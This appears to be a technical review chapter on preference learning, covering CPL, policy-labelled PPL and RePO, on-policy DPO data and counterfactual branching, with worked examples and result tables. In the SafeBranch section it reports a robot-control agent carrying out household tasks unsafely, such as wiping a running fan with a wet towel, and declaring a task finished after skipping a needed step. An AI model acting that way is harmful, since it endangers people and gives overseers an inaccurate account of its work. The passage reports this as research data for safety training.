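In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) assume that people choose between segments by summed optimal advantage, and use this assumption to train a policy directly. Dandekar and colleagues used this method, CPL, in their grid simulations.

The derivation takes two steps. CPL looks for a policy that earns reward but also gets a bonus for acting randomly, so that it maximises the expected sum of $r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$. This is the penalised objective behind DPO without the reference policy. Its solution in every state is

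$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{A^*(s,a)/\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad A^*(s,a)=\beta\log\pi^*(a\mid s).$$

Suppose a robot's last choice is between rewards of 2 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The state's value is $\log(e^2+e^0)=2.13$, so the two advantages are −0.13 and −2.13. The optimal policy picks the two actions 88% and 12% of the time, and the logarithms of those probabilities are the advantages.

The second step puts $\beta\log\pi_\theta$ in place of the advantage in the Bradley-Terry formula. Without discounting, the loss is

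$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPL}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)-\beta\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)\Big)\Big].$$

CPL looks like DPO applied to segments, but it has no start, end or chance terms that need to cancel. In DPO, those terms came from rewriting a partial return using the optimal policy. An optimal advantage already subtracts the value of the state it starts from, accounts for what should follow, and averages over chance. CPL can therefore compare a clip of an upright robot with a clip of a fallen one, provided that people judge by optimal advantage. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case of CPL with one-step segments from a single state.

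One could also train a separate network to predict advantages and then extract a policy from it, but it is hard to make that network satisfy $\sum_a e^{A(s,a)/\beta}=1$ in every state. A policy satisfies this constraint automatically because its probabilities add up to 1. The constraint also rules out the arbitrary constant that caused trouble in the corridor. With $\beta$ equal to 1, adding 1.5 to every log-probability would make the probabilities add up to about 4.5, so no policy can represent the change.

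### Actions that nobody compared

With unlimited labels that follow the assumed model, CPL recovers the optimal policy. Real datasets don't cover every action, and Hejna and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single state and three actions. Labellers compare only the first two actions and split evenly between them. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these labels perfectly, but so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which usually chooses the third action even though no labeller has seen it.

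To discourage this, CPL multiplies the rejected segment's sum by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 1, the loss rises from 0.69 for both policies to 0.88 for the first and 1.43 for the second. This favours policies that stay close to recorded behaviour. It's a sensible precaution, although it doesn't show whether the third action was good.

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, such as opening a drawer and picking an object out of a bin. They recorded policies that succeeded about half the time and cut the recordings into 64-step segments. They mainly compared CPL with P-IQL, which fits a reward model to the preferences and then trains a policy on the recorded data with Implicit Q-Learning, an offline method.

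With 2,500 segments and a label for every possible pair, CPL's success rate was 8 to 13 percentage points higher than P-IQL's on all six tasks. With 20,000 segments and one label for every two segments, its success rate was higher on five of them. When the policies worked from camera images, the advantage shrank, and with sparse labels the two methods performed about equally. CPL was still simpler, and on images it trained 2.1 million parameters in 10.2 hours, while P-IQL trained 9.6 million in 16.5 hours.

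A program generated the labels by estimating optimal advantage with an expert policy's $Q$ function, so they matched CPL's assumption. P-IQL assumes partial return, but this mismatch may not have hurt it much, since using exact optimal advantages as rewards still leads to an optimal policy.

### When a weak policy's mistakes look like bad luck

CPL scores each action as if optimal behaviour followed it. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, object that this treats every clip as if an optimal policy had produced it. In their example with two states, $s_2$ looks better in clips from a weak policy, with a score of 10, while $s_1$ looks better in clips from the optimal policy, with a score of 20. A learning algorithm can reconcile these results if it is given the policy behind each clip, but if it assumes that one optimal policy produced them all, it has to attribute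 the disagreement to chance.

A made-up example shows how this goes wrong. Let $s_1$ lead to a narrow doorway and $s_2$ to a wide corridor. The optimal policy always gets through the doorway and earns 20, while the weak policy always hits the frame and earns 0. Either policy earns 10 in the corridor. If four out of five recordings at the doorway come from the weak policy, the average reward there is 4. The learner concludes that the doorway is worse than the corridor, even though the optimal policy would earn twice as much there. Cho and colleagues call this confusion *likelihood mismatch*.

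CPL may not make this mistake, because it learns only from people's choices and never estimates how often going through the doorway succeeds. If labellers judge the turn towards the doorway by what a perfect driver could achieve, they will approve of it in every clip, including those where the robot then hits the frame. CPL would then learn the correct turn from either policy's recordings. The objection applies when labels reflect what the policy in the clip is likely to do next.

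Cho and colleagues assume that they do. Their method, PPL, scores a segment from policy $\pi$ by

$$S_{\text{policy}}(\tau)=\sum_t\big[Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)\big].$$

Each term is the value of taking the action and then following $\pi$, minus the best value available in that state. Its negative is the *policy-labelled regret*. Knox and colleagues instead used "regret" for the negative of the optimal advantage, which doesn't depend on which policy produced the behaviour.

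In the corridor, two clips of the same behaviour can have the same summed optimal advantage but different policy-labelled scores. Suppose an optimal robot and the clumsy robot, which steps towards the goal only three times in four, both start five steps away and happen to take three steps towards the goal. Both clips have a summed optimal advantage of 0, and the optimal robot's policy-labelled score is also 0. The clumsy robot's first step has a value of −1 − 8 = −9, because the robot needs eight more moves on average from four steps away. The best possible value was −5, so the step scores −4. The next two steps score −3 and −2, which brings the clumsy robot's policy-labelled score to −9.

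PPL's preference model therefore predicts that people will choose the optimal robot's clip 99.99% of the time, although the two clips look identical. Labellers could do this only if they knew which robot they were watching. The score also counts the clumsy robot's expected delay of two moves after the clip ends three times, once at each step, which accounts for 6 of the 9 points. The other 3 points are for delays that were likely during the clip but didn't happen.

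The evidence that videos of bad driving change people's choices somewhat supports the idea that labellers consider which policy produced a clip, but it doesn't show that they penalise a good clip this heavily because of the policy that produced it.

### What a policy's later mistakes cost

To train with this score, PPL has to express $Q^\pi$ without knowing the rewards. It can do this because the difference between the optimal policy's value and another policy's value depends only on how differently the two policies act, a result Cho and colleagues call the policy deviation theorem.

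Take a single state first. Suppose the robot follows $\pi$ there and the optimal policy afterwards. Since $Q^*(s,a)=V^*(s)+\beta\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$, the value is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^*(s,a)-\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]=V^*(s)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

In the choice between rewards of 2 and 0, a robot that tosses a coin gets an average reward of 1 plus a randomness bonus of 0.69. Its total of 1.69 is 0.43 less than the optimal 2.13 (subtracting before rounding). The KL divergence of the coin toss from the optimal policy, which picks the larger reward 88% of the time and the smaller 12%, is also 0.43.

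If the robot keeps following $\pi$, it pays this cost in every later state it reaches. Adding up the costs gives the theorem:

$$Q^*(s,a)-Q^\pi(s,a)=\beta\,\bar D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*;s,a),\qquad \bar D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*;s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{l\ge1}\gamma^l\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_l)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_l)\big)\Big].$$

The expectation covers the trajectories that $\pi$ could produce after action $a$. The sum starts at the next state because the action in the current state has already happened. Each term of PPL's score is therefore

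$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^*(s)=\beta\big[\log\pi^*(a\mid s)-\bar D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*;s,a)\big].$$

The first part is CPL's score. The second part is how much is lost by continuing to follow $\pi$. As in CPL, training replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy $\pi_\theta$ and fits the difference in scores to people's choices. The second part moves $\pi_\theta$ closer to the policy that produced the preferred segment and further from the one that produced the rejected segment.

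### Estimating the cost from one recording

Computing $\bar D$ properly would mean running the recorded policy again and again from every step of every segment. Cho and colleagues instead treat the rest of the recorded segment as the only continuation and look $L$ steps ahead:

$$\bar D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\theta;s_t,a_t)\approx\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi(a_{t+l}\mid s_{t+l})}{\pi_\theta(a_{t+l}\mid s_{t+l})}.$$

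When $L$ is 0, the term disappears and PPL becomes CPL. The estimate takes little compute but is crude, because it relies on one continuation, which can be unusually lucky or unlucky. Averaging over new runs from the same state would give a better estimate. The formula also divides the total by $L$, whereas the theorem does not, so in the formula twenty steps of bad driving count no more than five equally bad ones.

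The estimate also limits the effect of knowing the policy. The recorded policy's probabilities stay fixed as $\pi_\theta$ learns. They raise or lower the model's predicted preference for a pair, which changes the size of the update from that pair's label but not how the update is weighted across actions. Those weights come from the other part of the ratio, $\log\pi_\theta$, which counts each action again for every earlier step that looks ahead to it. If $L$ is 5, the first action in a segment has a weight of 1, and the weight rises to 2 by the sixth action and stays there.

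Researchers often don't know which policy made an old recording. Cho and colleagues then use a *pseudo-label*, meaning they assume that a deterministic policy took exactly the recorded actions. This removes the recorded policy's part of the ratio and leaves only the extra weight on later actions. The program can therefore run, but the pseudo-label contains no information about how good the recorded policy was.

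### Robot arms with mixed recordings

Cho and colleagues compared the methods on the same six MetaWorld tasks, again with 64-step segments. Their homogeneous datasets came from policies that succeeded about half the time. The mixed datasets added recordings from policies that succeeded about a fifth of the time. Both kinds came in a dense version, with labels for all pairs, and a sparse version, with one comparison per segment. The table gives the success rates on the mixed sparse data.

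| Task | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking | 48.0% | 18.0% | 83.8% |
| Button Press | 71.0% | 50.8% | 83.5% |
| Door Open | 44.1% | 18.5% | 34.3% |
| Drawer Open | 47.5% | 32.1% | 60.8% |
| Plate Slide | 72.0% | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| Sweep Into | 64.3% | 55.5% | 63.3% |

PPL did better than CPL on every task here, and by a very large margin on Bin Picking. P-IQL did better than PPL on three tasks, but the difference was clear only on Door Open. Across all 24 combinations of task and dataset, PPL beat CPL in 22 and P-IQL in 14. PPL used about 6.3% as many parameters as P-IQL.

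PPL worked well on these datasets, but the results don't show that mixed policies were CPL's main problem. On the homogeneous sparse data, PPL led CPL on Bin Picking by 87.2% to 26.5%. Averaged over the six tasks, PPL's lead on sparse data was about 21 points with homogeneous recordings and 26 with mixed ones, so most of the gap existed without the weaker recordings. Confusion between strong and weak policies can't explain that part of the gap. Cho and colleagues' objection still applies to the homogeneous data, though, because a policy that succeeds half the time is also far from optimal.

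Data preparation seems to have mattered a great deal. On the datasets that Hejna and colleagues released, PPL and CPL performed about equally well. Those recordings also came from policies with a success rate of about 50%, but the original code cut off each recording after the robot succeeded. Cho and colleagues kept the full recordings and skipped a step that had made the labelling program more accurate, so their labels may have been noisier. CPL's published success rate on Bin Picking with sparse labels was 83.2% on the old data, similar to PPL's on the new data.

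The best evidence that knowing the policy helps comes from a test that replaced the true policy with a pseudo-label. PPL's performance dropped only slightly on homogeneous data but substantially on mixed data. This is consistent with the policy's identity helping mainly when clips come from different sources. It also suggests that most of PPL's advantage over CPL on homogeneous data came from something else, such as the extra weight on later actions.

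The labels for these clips came from a trained critic's estimates of regret, not from people. The critic is the part of an expert policy that predicts future returns. Such labels may favour methods that assume regret over P-IQL, but it is less clear whether they favour PPL over CPL. Cho and colleagues aimed to follow the earlier labelling procedure, and an expert's critic estimates what happens when the expert continues. Labels made this way are closer to the optimal advantage that CPL assumes than to policy-labelled regret. If these labels were made that way, the experiment didn't test whether labels depend on the policy that produced the clip, and PPL may have won because it copes better with limited and noisy data.

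Learning online avoids the problem of unknown policies because the program can store each policy's probabilities as it collects the clips. Starting from random behaviour, an online version of PPL performed about as well as PEBBLE on five tasks while using 8.8% as many parameters.

### The same idea without chance

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to text in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* and call it RePO. They restore the reference policy, so $\log\pi_\theta$ becomes $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in the part of the score that PPL shares with CPL. They leave the penalty for a policy's later mistakes unchanged.

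The original argument for taking the policy into account does not carry over to language models. A robot that hits a door frame may have steered badly or slipped, and the recording may not show which. When a language model writes a wrong line in a proof, the transition is not random, so bad luck cannot be mistaken for a bad policy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a psychological reason instead. They argue that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue and comparing it with what the writer could have done differently.

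That is a plausible account of someone reading half a proof, but it fits a finished answer less well. The policy-labelled score can differ between two identical correct answers, even though a reader has no reason to prefer the one from the better model. Suppose the optimal robot and the clumsy robot both walk straight to the goal in the corridor. Their returns are equal, but their policy-labelled scores are 0 and −10, because the clumsy robot could have gone wrong on the way. Section 3 showed that the preference models agree when the comparison is between complete responses to one prompt, but that result doesn't extend to this score.

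Kim and colleagues trained mainly on finished answers. For the mathematics tests, a single model wrote all the solutions, and a program labelled those with the correct final answer as preferred. The labels therefore couldn't depend on which model wrote a solution. For the general tests, four models wrote the responses, and GPT-5-mini scored them.

The table compares RePO with DPO and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from unpaired feedback, on two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. Arena-Hard is a test of general requests in which another model scores the responses. The other rows are mathematics benchmarks, with scores averaged over five runs. All figures are percentages.

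| Benchmark | DPO, 1.7B | KTO, 1.7B | RePO, 1.7B | DPO, 4B | KTO, 4B | RePO, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K | 76.1 | 79.4 | 79.3 | 87.7 | 91.7 | 89.4 |
| MATH | 48.9 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 56.3 | 66.7 | 63.8 |
| AMC23 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 33.0 | 35.5 | 43.5 | 38.0 |
| Minerva | 15.1 | 16.4 | 20.5 | 24.6 | 26.8 | 21.7 |

RePO usually did better than DPO, but KTO beat RePO on all five benchmarks in the table with the larger model. With the smaller model, RePO did best on two of the five and also beat KTO on AlpacaEval 2, another test of general requests, by 36.6% to 34.7%. KTO has no term for the policy that produced a response, so these results don't show that such a term is necessary.

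The comparison with DPO on mathematics is also uneven. Kim and colleagues tuned the training settings only for RePO and its pseudo-label version, and chose a learning rate ten times that of the other methods. On the general tests they tuned every method, which makes RePO's lead over DPO there more convincing.

RePO's estimate may help simply because it gives more weight to later tokens, which usually contain the answer in a mathematics problem. At each token, it averages over all the tokens still to come, so tokens near the end appear in more averages. In a 100-token solution, the last token's log-probability has about 6.2 times the weight of the first token's.

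This may also explain the result of an experiment in which the researchers cut the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and added preference pairs that ranked the full solution above the shortened one. The extra pairs raised DPO's score on GSM8K from 72.6% to 77.7% but hardly changed RePO's. Kim and colleagues conclude that RePO already penalises unfinished reasoning as people do. Extra weight on the ending would produce much the same result without any model of human judgement. The size of DPO's gain is also uncertain, since ordinary DPO scored 77.3% on the same benchmark with the same size of model in the paper's main comparison.

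### Responses from the model being trained

For language models, who wrote the responses matters for a more practical reason. Preference data are *on-policy* if the model in training wrote the responses and *off-policy* if they came from another source, such as an older version or another model. In CPL's example with three actions, a policy trained on labels for only the first two could still choose the third 80% of the time. A labeller shown samples from that policy would see the third action almost at once. On-policy data cover what the model currently does, including behaviour that no old dataset contains.

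The disadvantage is that a weak model may have little good behaviour to compare. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO in two rounds, using either existing responses from UltraFeedback or new responses from the models themselves. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

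| Training data | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Existing responses | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own responses | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Existing, then existing | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Existing, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from training on its own responses as from training on existing ones, and two rounds on its own responses took it to 44.5%. Zephyr gained more than twice as much from existing responses in the first round, but then improved more from its own. Phi-2 got slightly worse when it trained on its own responses, both at the start and after a round of training on existing ones.

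Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages of training, in which a model first needs varied responses to learn what the labeller likes, and later needs high-quality ones to refine what it can already do. Zephyr's results fit this explanation well, since its own responses became more useful after it had trained on existing ones. But the existing responses also differed from the models' own in quality and variety, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of being on-policy. Phi-2's changes were also small, and the experiment used a preference model instead of human labellers throughout.

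The DPO loss and the labeller were the same for both kinds of data, and only the responses being compared differed. A policy can therefore benefit from training on its own recent behaviour even when the meaning of a label doesn't depend on which policy produced the response.

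## What does a counterfactual trajectory add to a comparison?

A language model can train on several of its own responses to one prompt, but a robot's recent clips usually start in different places. A label comparing two such clips therefore reflects both how well the robot acted and where it started. A *counterfactual trajectory* gives the robot a second attempt from the same starting point, by showing what could have followed from a state the robot actually reached.

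### Three choices behind a second attempt

Suppose the water-carrying robot reached the fork, took the wet tiles and spilled the water. To find out what else could have happened, a researcher returns a simulator to the fork, makes the robot turn onto the carpet and lets its usual policy steer from there. The counterfactual is *policy-sampled* because a stated policy chose the actions after the turn. Three choices define it:

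- the *branch state*, from which both continuations run (here, the fork)
- the alternative tried there, which can be a single action or a whole policy
- the policy that continues afterwards

An unrelated run in which the robot took the carpet would be less useful for comparison, because the robot might have started with a half-empty cup or come from another room. The comparison would then reflect those differences as well as the choice of route.

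Under the optimal-advantage model, a labeller who sees only the run over the tiles already compares it with the best thing the robot could have done. The labeller has to imagine that alternative, so it depends on how well they think the robot can walk on carpet. A run sampled from a policy instead shows what that policy did on the carpet, including any spills.

People can also write counterfactual trajectories by hand. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) uses the example of annotated chess games. In one game, the annotator marks Black's thirteenth move as a mistake, names a somewhat better move and gives the moves that might have followed. This counterfactual starts from the same position as the actual continuation, but an expert chose its moves, and the player might have continued differently.

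### From simulated rollouts to preference queries

The use of policy-sampled alternatives in preference learning goes back to Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, one of the two 2011 papers that Kaufmann and colleagues put at the start of the field. The longer 2012 paper by Fürnkranz and colleagues sets out the method in full. It needs a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns the next state, and it runs as follows:

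1. The program picks a set of sample states.
2. In each state, it tries an action and then follows the current policy. It repeats this up to $K$ times and averages the returns, which estimates the action's $Q$ value under that policy.
3. It does the same for the other actions and records a preference for each pair whose averages differ significantly.
4. A learning algorithm uses these preferences to rank the actions in any state, and the top-ranked action becomes the new policy's choice.
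5. The loop starts again with the new policy.

An earlier method by Lagoudakis and Parr used the same simulated runs, called rollouts, but learned from a state only if one action was significantly better than all the others. Fürnkranz and colleagues also learn from comparisons between mediocre actions. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, with nine possible pushes, their method got at least one preference from 78% of the sample states, while the earlier method could use 27%.

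Running several branches from one state also yields more comparisons per simulated step, because each branch can be compared with all the others, so five actions give ten pairs. When the researchers tried only two randomly chosen actions per state, the policy learned about as much from each preference, but collecting the preferences took more simulated steps.

The preferences in the pole task came from numerical rewards, so the program could have learned from the rewards directly. A second study, on simulated cancer treatment, had none. An earlier study had assigned −60 to a patient's death, which Fürnkranz and colleagues call "rather arbitrary". They instead rank one course of treatment above another if the patient survives only under the first. If the patient survives both, one treatment ranks above the other only if it is at least as good on both toxicity and final tumour size. Unlike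 a real patient, a simulated one can receive both a high dose and a low dose at the same point in the illness.

Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, ran two different policies from the same state and asked a labeller which run was better. Each policy continued its own run, so the alternative was a whole policy. The runs lasted 10 steps in most of their tasks and 300 steps, or a few seconds, in a bicycle simulator.

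Their labeller does not compare returns. The model assumes a target policy that the labeller has in mind, and $d(\tau)$ is the average distance between a run $\tau$ and the runs that the target policy would produce from the same state. The probability of preferring $\tau$ to $\tau'$ is

$$P(\tau\succ\tau')=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\tau')-d(\tau)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one, and $\sigma$ sets how often the labeller makes mistakes. The shared start matters for this model because the target policy's run depends on where it begins. A program played the labeller in the experiments, so they show that the learning method can work but not that people judge clips this way.

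### What cancels and what remains

Take two trajectories that share their first $b$ steps and reach the branch state $s_b$. One then takes action $a$ and the other takes $a'$, and policy $\pi$ continues both until the task ends. Let $G$ be the discounted return from the branch state onwards. Every reward before the branch appears in both totals, so

$$R(\tau)-R(\tau')=\gamma^b\big[G(a)-G(a')\big],$$

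and over many continuations the average difference is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)-R(\tau')\big]=\gamma^b\big[Q^\pi(s_b,a)-Q^\pi(s_b,a')\big].$$

The comparison therefore estimates which action is better when $\pi$ chooses all later actions. Subtracting $V^\pi(s_b)$ from both $Q$ values converts them to advantages and leaves their difference unchanged. If the two trajectories instead follow different policies from the branch state onward, as in Wilson and colleagues' queries, the average difference in return is the difference between the policies' values in that state.

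Suppose the robot spent seven steps walking to the fork, losing 1 point per step. A dry run over the tiles then returns 1 instead of 8, and the carpet run returns −1 instead of 6. The difference is still 2, and it would still be 2 if the robot had wandered for a hundred steps first.

The chess annotations show the same distinction, with one set of symbols for moves and another for positions. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that an excellent move may be the only one that avoids immediate defeat but still leave the player in a poor position. A position symbol depends partly on how the game stood before the move, while a move symbol compares the move with the alternatives available at that point.

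When a reward model trains on the pair, the upward and downward pushes from Section 4 also cancel for any step that appears in both clips. If the robot beeped on its way to the fork, the beep gets no credit for what happened afterwards, though a beep after the fork can still get credit by accident.

A shared start also removes one source of doubt about what people judge. If both Atari clips begin with the same number of lives, labellers don't have to ignore how many the agent has left. People in the delivery game gave weight to the value of the start state, and a shared start cancels that too, but the value of the end state does not cancel if the clips stop early in different states.

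For DPO, branching from a shared state removes the start term from Section 2 but doesn't by itself remove the end and chance terms. Whether the earlier steps cancel also depends on the score being a sum over steps. *Preference Transformer* can weight the shared steps differently in a clip that ends in a spill than in one that doesn't, so they may not fully cancel.

### How much more reliable are the labels?

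A made-up example shows how much a shared start can help. Suppose one action is better than another by 1 point in every state. Start states vary in value, with a standard deviation of 5, because some put the robot close to the table and others put it far away. Luck during each continuation adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The labeller always picks the trajectory with the higher return.

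If the two trajectories have separate starts, the difference between their returns has a mean of 1 and a variance of $5^2+5^2+1^2+1^2=52$. The labeller picks the better action with probability $\Phi(1/\sqrt{52})$. A shared start removes the two $5^2$ terms, which leaves a variance of 2. Averaging four continuations per branch reduces the variance to 0.5.

| What the labeller compares | Standard deviation of the difference | Better action chosen |
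|---|---|---|
| One run each, separate starts | 7.21 | 55.5% |
| One run each, shared start | 1.41 | 76.0% |
| Average of four runs each, shared start | 0.71 | 92.1% |

With separate starts, a label identifies the better action only 55.5% of the time, even though the labeller never misreads a return. Running four continuations from each separate start would raise this only to 55.6%, because almost all the noise comes from the starts. A majority vote over nine shared-start comparisons would identify the better action 96% of the time, whereas with separate starts it would take about 220 comparisons to reach 95%.

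The advantage of a shared start depends on how much the starts differ. If their standard deviation were 1 instead of 5, separate starts would give the right order 69.1% of the time, not far below the 76.0% for a shared start. With many labels, a reward model can also learn that some starts are better than others and allow for this, so its final error may be smaller than the error in a single label. With a shared start, the model doesn't have to learn this first.

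People would find it hard to achieve the result in the last row of the table, because they would have to watch eight clips and average them in their heads. They could instead judge four pairs, with one continuation per branch in each pair. A majority vote, with a coin toss for ties, would then be right 85.5% of the time. This uses the same eight runs but loses some information, since a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

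### Same-state pairs for a household robot

*SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares trajectory pairs from a shared state with pairs from separate runs. The agent is Qwen3-VL-32B, a model that reads images and text, and it controls a simulated robot doing household tasks. It often completes a task unsafely. For example, it may clean a dusty electric fan by wiping it with a wet paper towel while the fan is still running.

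The researchers build each pair in five steps:

1. The agent attempts a task. Checks built into the benchmark flag a hazard, either just before a dangerous action or after the agent has finished the task but left, say, a tap running.
2. GPT-4o writes a short hint, such as to turn the fan off first. For a hazard found at the end, it also picks the step to go back to.
3. The program restores the simulator to the chosen step, and the agent proposes another action with the hint in front of it.
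4. The program deletes the hint, so that the safe and the unsafe action have the same context.
5. A language model and then the researchers themselves discard pairs in which, for example, the new action doesn't remove the hazard.

This produced 475 pairs from 78 training tasks. In the same time, it yielded about 5.2 times as many usable pairs as sampling ordinary runs and waiting for a safe and an unsafe action to turn up in the same state. The researchers briefly trained the agent to imitate the safe actions, then applied the DPO loss to the pairs.

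For comparison, they used DPO on whole trajectories, pairing safe runs with unsafe ones. In a second version, both runs also had to complete the task. They kept the amount of data equal and drew it from the same agent's runs. The table gives the share of tasks the agent completed safely. The first test used 32 new tasks, the second added an unexpected object to each scene, and the third changed the object the robot had to handle.

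| Training | New tasks | Added object | Changed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Imitation of safe actions | 21.9% | 34.7% | 43.4% |
| Separate runs | 0.0% | 11.8% | 7.5% |
| Separate runs, both completing the task | 0.0% | 9.7% | 6.3% |
| Same-state pairs, after imitation | 28.1% | 35.5% | 46.9% |

On all three tests, training on same-state pairs worked far better than training on separate runs. One task was to put a peach on a dirty plate. The agent trained on separate runs put the peach down without wiping the plate and declared the task finished, while the agent trained on same-state pairs wiped the plate first.

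Most of the improvement over the untrained agent, however, came from imitation. The untrained agent safely completed 1 of the 32 new tasks. Imitation alone raised this to 7, and the same-state pairs added 2 more. On the test with an added object, the pairs added less than 1 percentage point over imitation alone.

Lee and colleagues don't say whether the agents trained on separate runs started with the same imitation stage. If they didn't, part of the gap could come from that stage. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because DPO on the same-state pairs still reached 25.0% on the new tasks without any imitation. APO-zero, a related training loss, also used without imitation, reached 30.6% and 39.1% on the other two tests, well above the results for separate runs.

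The effect of the hints is harder to separate from the effect of the shared state. The safe actions in the same-state pairs came from an agent that had just received advice from GPT-4o, and the pairs then went through two rounds of filtering. The agent produced its own safe runs without that advice. The researchers could have isolated the effect of the shared state by keeping the same actions but pairing each safe action with an unsafe one from a different state.

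When the researchers left the hints in the training prompts instead of deleting them, and tested the agent without hints, safe completions on the new tasks fell from 28.1% to 13.8%. In one case, the agent's written reasoning referred to guidance it had not received. Two actions in the same simulator state therefore do not make a fair pair if one depends on information the agent will not have later.

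The small differences in the table mean little. Each method was trained once, and the first test has only 32 tasks, so each task changes the score by about 3 percentage points. The researchers also chose when to stop training by looking at results on those same tasks. The score for same-state pairs was 28.1% at the chosen checkpoint but 16.1% at the next one they tested.

The DPO loss in this experiment compares only the two actions at the branch state, although what the agent does afterwards affects whether an action counts as safe. The experiment therefore supports branching as a way to find informative pairs of actions, but it doesn't test whether people or reward models learn more from two full continuations.

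### Luck after the branch

In a policy-sampled counterfactual, the simulator usually draws new chance events after the branch, so the trajectories can differ in luck as well as in the choice, although the word "counterfactual" can suggest that only the choice changes. The robot may happen to cross the tiles when they are dry but stumble on the carpet, and the comparison will reflect both chance events.

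A simulator can reduce this noise by using the same random numbers in both continuations, so that both robots meet the same draught. If this made half of the variance from luck common to both continuations, the shared-start figure would rise from 76.0% to 84.1%. Sharing random numbers helps only when the same event affects both continuations in a similar way, so it would not help with a wet patch on the tiles if the other robot is on the carpet.

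More comparisons don't always help either. In Section 2's example, both routes began in the same state, and the shortcut was worse on average because it sometimes ended in a crash. An error-free labeller who compares one run of each still prefers the shortcut 80% of the time, and a majority vote over many pairs makes that wrong answer almost certain. Averaging the returns before comparing them works. The labeller then prefers the safe route 59% of the time with four runs of the shortcut and 89% of the time with ten.

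The main version of Fürnkranz and colleagues' method compares the average returns of actions. A second version needs no numerical rewards because it counts how often each action does better, then tests whether the count could be due to chance. The two versions gave similar results in preliminary experiments, but they would give opposite answers for the shortcut, where a rare outcome is much worse than the usual one is good.

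### The better action depends on who continues

Suppose the robot stands at a cupboard and can take one cup or two. One cup is worth 1 point. Two cups are worth 3 if the robot keeps them level all the way to the table and −2 if it drops them. With perfect follow-up, taking two cups is clearly better. If the current policy drops them 60% of the time, two cups are worth

$$0.4\times 3+0.6\times(-2)=0,$$

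so taking one cup is better by a full point. The order changes at an error rate of 40%.

Both answers are correct, but for different policies. Letting the current policy continue estimates $Q^\pi$, which shows what the robot should do now, whereas letting an expert continue estimates something close to the optimal advantage, which shows what the robot should do once it can carry two cups. Training the current robot on the expert's answer would lower its average from 1 to 0. This is the same problem as in the cliff-road example, except that the wrong assumption about skill is now built into the simulator instead of made by the labeller.

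Labels based on the current policy go out of date when the policy changes. If the robot later drops the cups only 20% of the time, two cups are worth 2, and an old preference for one cup now trains it toward the worse choice. Fürnkranz and colleagues avoid this by running new continuations each time the policy changes. This takes little effort when a program provides the labels, but human labellers would have to judge the new runs.

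The choice of branch states also matters. A robot that has learned to take one cup no longer visits states in which it is holding two, so if all the branch states come from its own recent behaviour, it never practises carrying two. Some branches have to start after the risky action of taking both cups for the robot to learn that it could get better at carrying them.

### When the alternatives are nearly the same

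A branch is useful only if the alternative differs enough from what happened. A trained robot policy often picks its motor commands from a narrow range, so two samples from the same state may turn the wheels by almost the same angle. If the gap between the two actions in the earlier example were 0.1 instead of 1, a shared-start comparison would rank them correctly only 52.8% of the time. Reaching 92.1% would take 400 continuations per branch, compared with 4 when the gap is 1.

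*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a related problem with using preferences to teach a network how a simulated world behaves. The labeller compares two predicted next states and picks the more realistic one. In tasks with continuous states, both predictions come from the same bell curve and tend to fall close to its centre. The paper reports that this produces more near-ties and less informative updates than in grid-based puzzles, where two predictions often put an object in different squares.

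Their method worked despite near-ties. In a first test on two continuous control tasks, the network learned about as well from preferences as from recorded transitions. But the labels came from a program that had access to the true next state and could rank two predictions however small the difference. A person comparing two almost identical images would often have to guess. The samples were also predictions of the next state, not actions, so the experiment shows how the problem arises but does not measure how serious it is for robot policies.

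The pole-balancing task provides more direct evidence about actions. When Fürnkranz and colleagues divided the same range of pushes into nine steps instead of three, the share of action pairs they could tell apart using rollouts fell from 63% to 54%. They attribute this to neighbouring actions becoming more alike.

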